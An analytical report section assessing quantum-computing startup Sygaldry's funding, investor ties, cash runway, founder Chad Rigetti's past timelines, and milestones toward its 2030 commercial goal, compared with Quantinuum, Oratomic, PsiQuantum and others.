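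An investor can reasonably back a project that will probably fail. Suppose a fund pays $50 million for 10 percent of a startup, and later sales of new shares reduce its stake to 5 percent. If the startup is worth $30 billion after eight years, the stake is worth $1.5 billion, or 30 times what the fund paid. If the startup fails, the fund loses its $50 million. With a 10 percent chance of success, the stake is worth $150 million on average, a return of about 15 percent a year, which is enough to justify the investment. With a 5 percent chance, the average is $75 million, or about 5 percent a year, which few venture funds would accept.

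The financing therefore shows that experienced investors saw a chance worth paying for, though they may not think success is likely. They can also gain before the technology works, at least on paper, if later investors pay more for the shares. The valuation of Oratomic, a California startup building neutral-atom computers, rose from $1.5 billion to $5.5 billion in three months, according to *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+* (Dotson, 2026). Money is also easy to raise at the moment. Latitude Media cites a McKinsey estimate that quantum startups raised $12.6 billion in 2025, more than six times as much as in 2024.

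### Connections between Sygaldry and its investors

Some of the investors have other ties to the company. QDNL Participations invested in both rounds, and its announcement, *We're backing Chad Rigetti's quantum-accelerated AI servers*, calls Rigetti a "QDNL Participations partner". The announcement's writer has known and worked with him for years. QDNL is open about the relationship, but its praise carries less weight than an outsider's would.

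The University of Michigan has invested in Sygaldry, and Sygaldry's August 2026 paper has two authors affiliated with the university. Nothing suggests that this influenced the results, but the investment and the paper are not independent endorsements of the company.

In 2021, Breakthrough took part in a $350 million financing of IonQ, a competitor that builds trapped-ion computers. A fund that holds both companies could profit even if Sygaldry's mixed design does not succeed.

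### What other companies have raised and spent

Sygaldry's $139 million is a lot for a startup of its age but little for a maker of quantum computers. In the same week of late 2026, the British company Riverlane raised $140 million for error correction alone, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Riverlane joins the quantum unicorn club with $140M in funding*. The French company Quandela raised €130 million for its plan to build fault-tolerant photonic quantum computers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *French quantum startup Quandela raises €130M for fault-tolerant roadmap*. Atom Computing (2026) puts its total at more than $300 million, though $100 million of that is a letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce.

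The leading companies have far more money than Sygaldry. PsiQuantum, which is building a photonic computer, raised $1 billion in a single round in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *PsiQuantum Raises $1 Billion to Build Million-Qubit Scale, Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2025). Since then, the Pentagon has offered it a conditional $150 million loan, and the chipmaker AMD plans to invest an undisclosed sum, as Popa (2026) reported in *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum*. IonQ had $3.5 billion in cash and investments after selling shares in October 2025.

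The dates these companies give are close together. Oratomic says its machine could be commercially useful before the end of the decade, according to The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Raises $300 Million Series A*. Quantinuum (2026) plans to launch a machine called Sol in 2027 and Apollo, its first fully fault-tolerant one, in 2029. Here are Sygaldry and three competitors:

| Company | Money | Stated goal |
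|---|---|---|
| Sygaldry | $139 million raised | Commercial production around 2030 |
| Rigetti Computing | About $600 million in cash, late 2025 | More than 300 qubits by mid-2028 |
| Oratomic | $775 million raised | Commercial usefulness before the end of the decade |
| Quantinuum | $2.1 billion in cash, June 2026 | Fault-tolerant machine in 2029 |

Spending is a better comparison than fundraising, because a company may hold cash for years. In the first half of 2026, Quantinuum used $129 million in its operations and spent another $39 million on equipment and other capital goods. At that rate, Sygaldry's $139 million would last five months. Quantinuum's research and development alone cost $165 million in 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *Quantinuum Inc. (QNT)*. The company reported a net loss of $597 million in the second quarter of 2026, but most of that came from employee shares and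 other items that used no cash.

Rigetti Computing, a much smaller company, spent $25.5 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Rigetti Computing Q3 2026* (2026). Sygaldry's $139 million would cover spending at that rate for about 16 months.

Sygaldry doesn't have to match these budgets. Quantinuum has about 800 employees and also pays to run and sell existing machines. A newcomer can buy parts and use published designs, so it may not need to develop everything itself. Rigetti Computing (2026) invested $15 million in Riverlane in November, partly to speed up its work on error correction for superconducting machines. According to SiliconANGLE, Oratomic argues that about 10,000 physical qubits are enough for a useful machine, far fewer than the million some competitors are aiming for.

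But Sygaldry has also taken on work that most of these companies avoid. It has to develop hardware for more than one type of qubit, a link between the types, and AI algorithms that would make the machine worth buying. If it saves money by needing fewer qubits, it will have to spend some of the savings on the link.

### How long $139 million lasts

A simple budget shows roughly how much work the money pays for. The assumptions are a cost of $350,000 per employee per year, including benefits and office space, and a team that grows from about 30 people as Sygaldry hires for its hardware program. The first year begins in April 2026.

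| Year | Average staff | Staff cost | Equipment and laboratories | Total spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $14 million | $10 million | $24 million |
| 2 | 75 | $26 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| 3 | 110 | $39 million | $30 million | $139 million |

Under this budget, the money would run out in the spring of 2029. If Sygaldry kept 30 employees and spent $10 million a year on equipment, the money would last almost seven years, but 30 people are unlikely to build a fault-tolerant computer. Quantinuum spends about $420,000 per employee per year, including equipment. At that rate, with an average of 75 employees, Sygaldry's money would last 4.4 years, until the second half of 2030. All three estimates ignore whatever the company spent before April 2026 and anything it earns.

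The money is thus probably enough for a serious prototype. QDNL Participations says Sygaldry will use it to expand the team and "deliver its first full-stack server prototype", meaning a complete machine with the hardware and the software to use it. Commercial production would also require a factory, suppliers, spare parts and people to install and repair the servers. Sygaldry will almost certainly have to raise more money before 2030, probably in 2028, and how easily it does so will depend on the results it can show by then.

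### Rigetti's earlier timetable

Rigetti has missed a public deadline before. He founded Rigetti Computing in 2013, and in August 2018 he announced that it would deploy a 128-qubit chip within 12 months. When the company went public in March 2022 by merging with a listed shell company (a SPAC), its largest machine had 80 qubits on two linked chips. Rigetti left the company at the end of that year.

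Eight years after the announcement, the company still hasn't reached 128 qubits. Its Cepheus system has 108, spread over 12 small linked chips, according to Qbitoro's *Rigetti Computing Stock (RGTI)*. This machine was late too. In late 2025 the company still aimed to have a system of more than 100 qubits by the end of that year, according to Parameter's *Rigetti Computing RGTI stock falls as quantum firms Q3 earnings disappoint*, but it reached its accuracy goal only in November 2026. Chad Rigetti had left almost four years earlier, so the later delay is better evidence of how hard the hardware is than of his judgment.

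The number of qubits is also a poor measure of progress. Raising the accuracy of Cepheus's two-qubit gates from 99.5 percent to 99.7 percent, the company's goal for mid-2028, would matter far more than adding another 20 qubits. With the surface-code formula and target from the comparison of qubit types, one logical qubit would need about 94,000 physical qubits at 99.5 percent accuracy and about 6,500 at 99.7 percent.

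Rigetti's 2018 miss is a good reason to expect his dates to slip, because the new goal is harder than the old one. A 128-qubit chip would have been a larger version of something his company already made. Nobody has yet built a fault-tolerant machine that combines several types of qubit and speeds up AI, and he has allowed only about four years for it. Still, one missed deadline is limited evidence about a new company with different hardware and colleagues, and few founders can match his experience of building a chip factory, selling access to working quantum computers and taking a company public.

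Rigetti Computing also shows that a company can have machines for sale and still be far from profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, thirteen years after its founding, it had revenue of $1.4 million and an operating loss of $33.2 million.

### Gartner's forecast and the 2030 goal

Gartner (2026), a firm that advises companies on technology, predicted in August that no enterprise AI workload at scale would run on quantum hardware by 2028. That prediction and Rigetti's goal of commercial production "around the end of the decade" could both prove right if quantum servers arrive in 2029 or 2030.

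A second forecast in the same announcement is harder to reconcile with his goal. Gartner expects fault-tolerant quantum computing for AI to remain in research and development, with too few logical qubits for "economically viable, end-to-end AI algorithms through 2030". If Gartner is right, Sygaldry could meet its goal only if "around" includes 2031 or if its servers speed up just one part of an AI calculation.

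Gartner's announcement includes no calculation behind either date, so its forecast is an informed opinion. It is also more pessimistic than the industry's own plans. S&P Global's *Momentum meets innovation* (2026) reports that manufacturers' plans point to early fault-tolerant systems before the decade ends. Techstrong also finds promised dates clustered in 2029 and 2030, but it lists a later checkpoint in 2033, because DARPA is assessing whether any company's approach can produce a useful, large-scale quantum computer by that year.

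Early fault-tolerant machines may be much too small for AI, so the manufacturers and Gartner could all be right. In 2025 IBM announced plans for a 2029 machine with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million gates, and a 2033 machine with 2,000 logical qubits that could run a billion. The example of a wavefunction flow with a one-million-weight network needed about 1.6 × 10¹¹ gates to prepare a single state, which is 1,600 times what the 2029 machine could run and 160 times what the 2033 machine could. To be useful for AI by 2030, Sygaldry would need either a much larger machine than IBM has planned or an algorithm that needs far fewer gates.

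### Milestones before 2030

Breakthrough Energy notes that ambitious hardware projects lack standard checkpoints like the successive trials in drug development. Outsiders can set checkpoints for Sygaldry by working backwards from 2030. The dates below are estimates that don't come from Sygaldry, and they assume rapid progress.

| By about | If the plan is on course | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | A published algorithm for a specific AI task, with the number of logical qubits and gates and a running time that includes loading and readout | More simulations on ordinary computers, without gate counts |
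| End of 2027 | A working link between two types of qubit, with its speed and error rate | Results only for separate components, or a quiet switch to one type |
| Mid-2028 | Logical qubits that become more reliable as their codes grow, and the transfer of one between types | Announcements that count only physical qubits |
| Late 2028 | A full-stack prototype that runs a small AI calculation with error correction | A demonstration without error correction |
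| End of 2028 | New financing of several hundred million dollars | Staff cuts, or a turn toward software for GPUs |
| End of 2029 | A test, repeatable by outsiders, in which the server beats GPUs on time, energy or cost with equally good answers | A comparison with a weak classical method, or one that counts steps instead of hours and joules |
| 2030 | Several servers of the same design in customers' data centers | One research machine in a laboratory |

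Quantinuum has just set a standard for Sygaldry's 2028 prototype. On 2 December 2026 it reported a universal fault-tolerant calculation on its Helios machine, with GPUs decoding the errors while the calculation ran (Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*). "Universal" means that the protected operations are enough to build any quantum algorithm. Decoding means using the error checks to work out which errors have occurred, and it has to keep pace with the quantum hardware. If Sygaldry's prototype can't do the same in late 2028, the company will be at least two years behind. Quantinuum is also preparing to install Helios in one of Oracle's AI data centers, so Sygaldry may not be the first to offer quantum hardware there.

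Turning toward software could help the business. Gartner recommends quantum-inspired methods, including tensor networks, that run on today's GPUs, and Sygaldry's paper shows that the company has people who can develop them. Revenue from such software could keep the company going, but it would not show that the quantum servers work.

The first milestone, an algorithm that would beat GPUs on paper, is the cheapest and the most informative. It needs a small team of theorists and no quantum hardware, and other researchers could check the result within weeks. If the link or the prototype is a year late, production may only move to 2031. If Sygaldry has no such algorithm by the end of 2027, its engineers will be designing a machine without knowing how many logical qubits it needs or how fast those qubits have to be.
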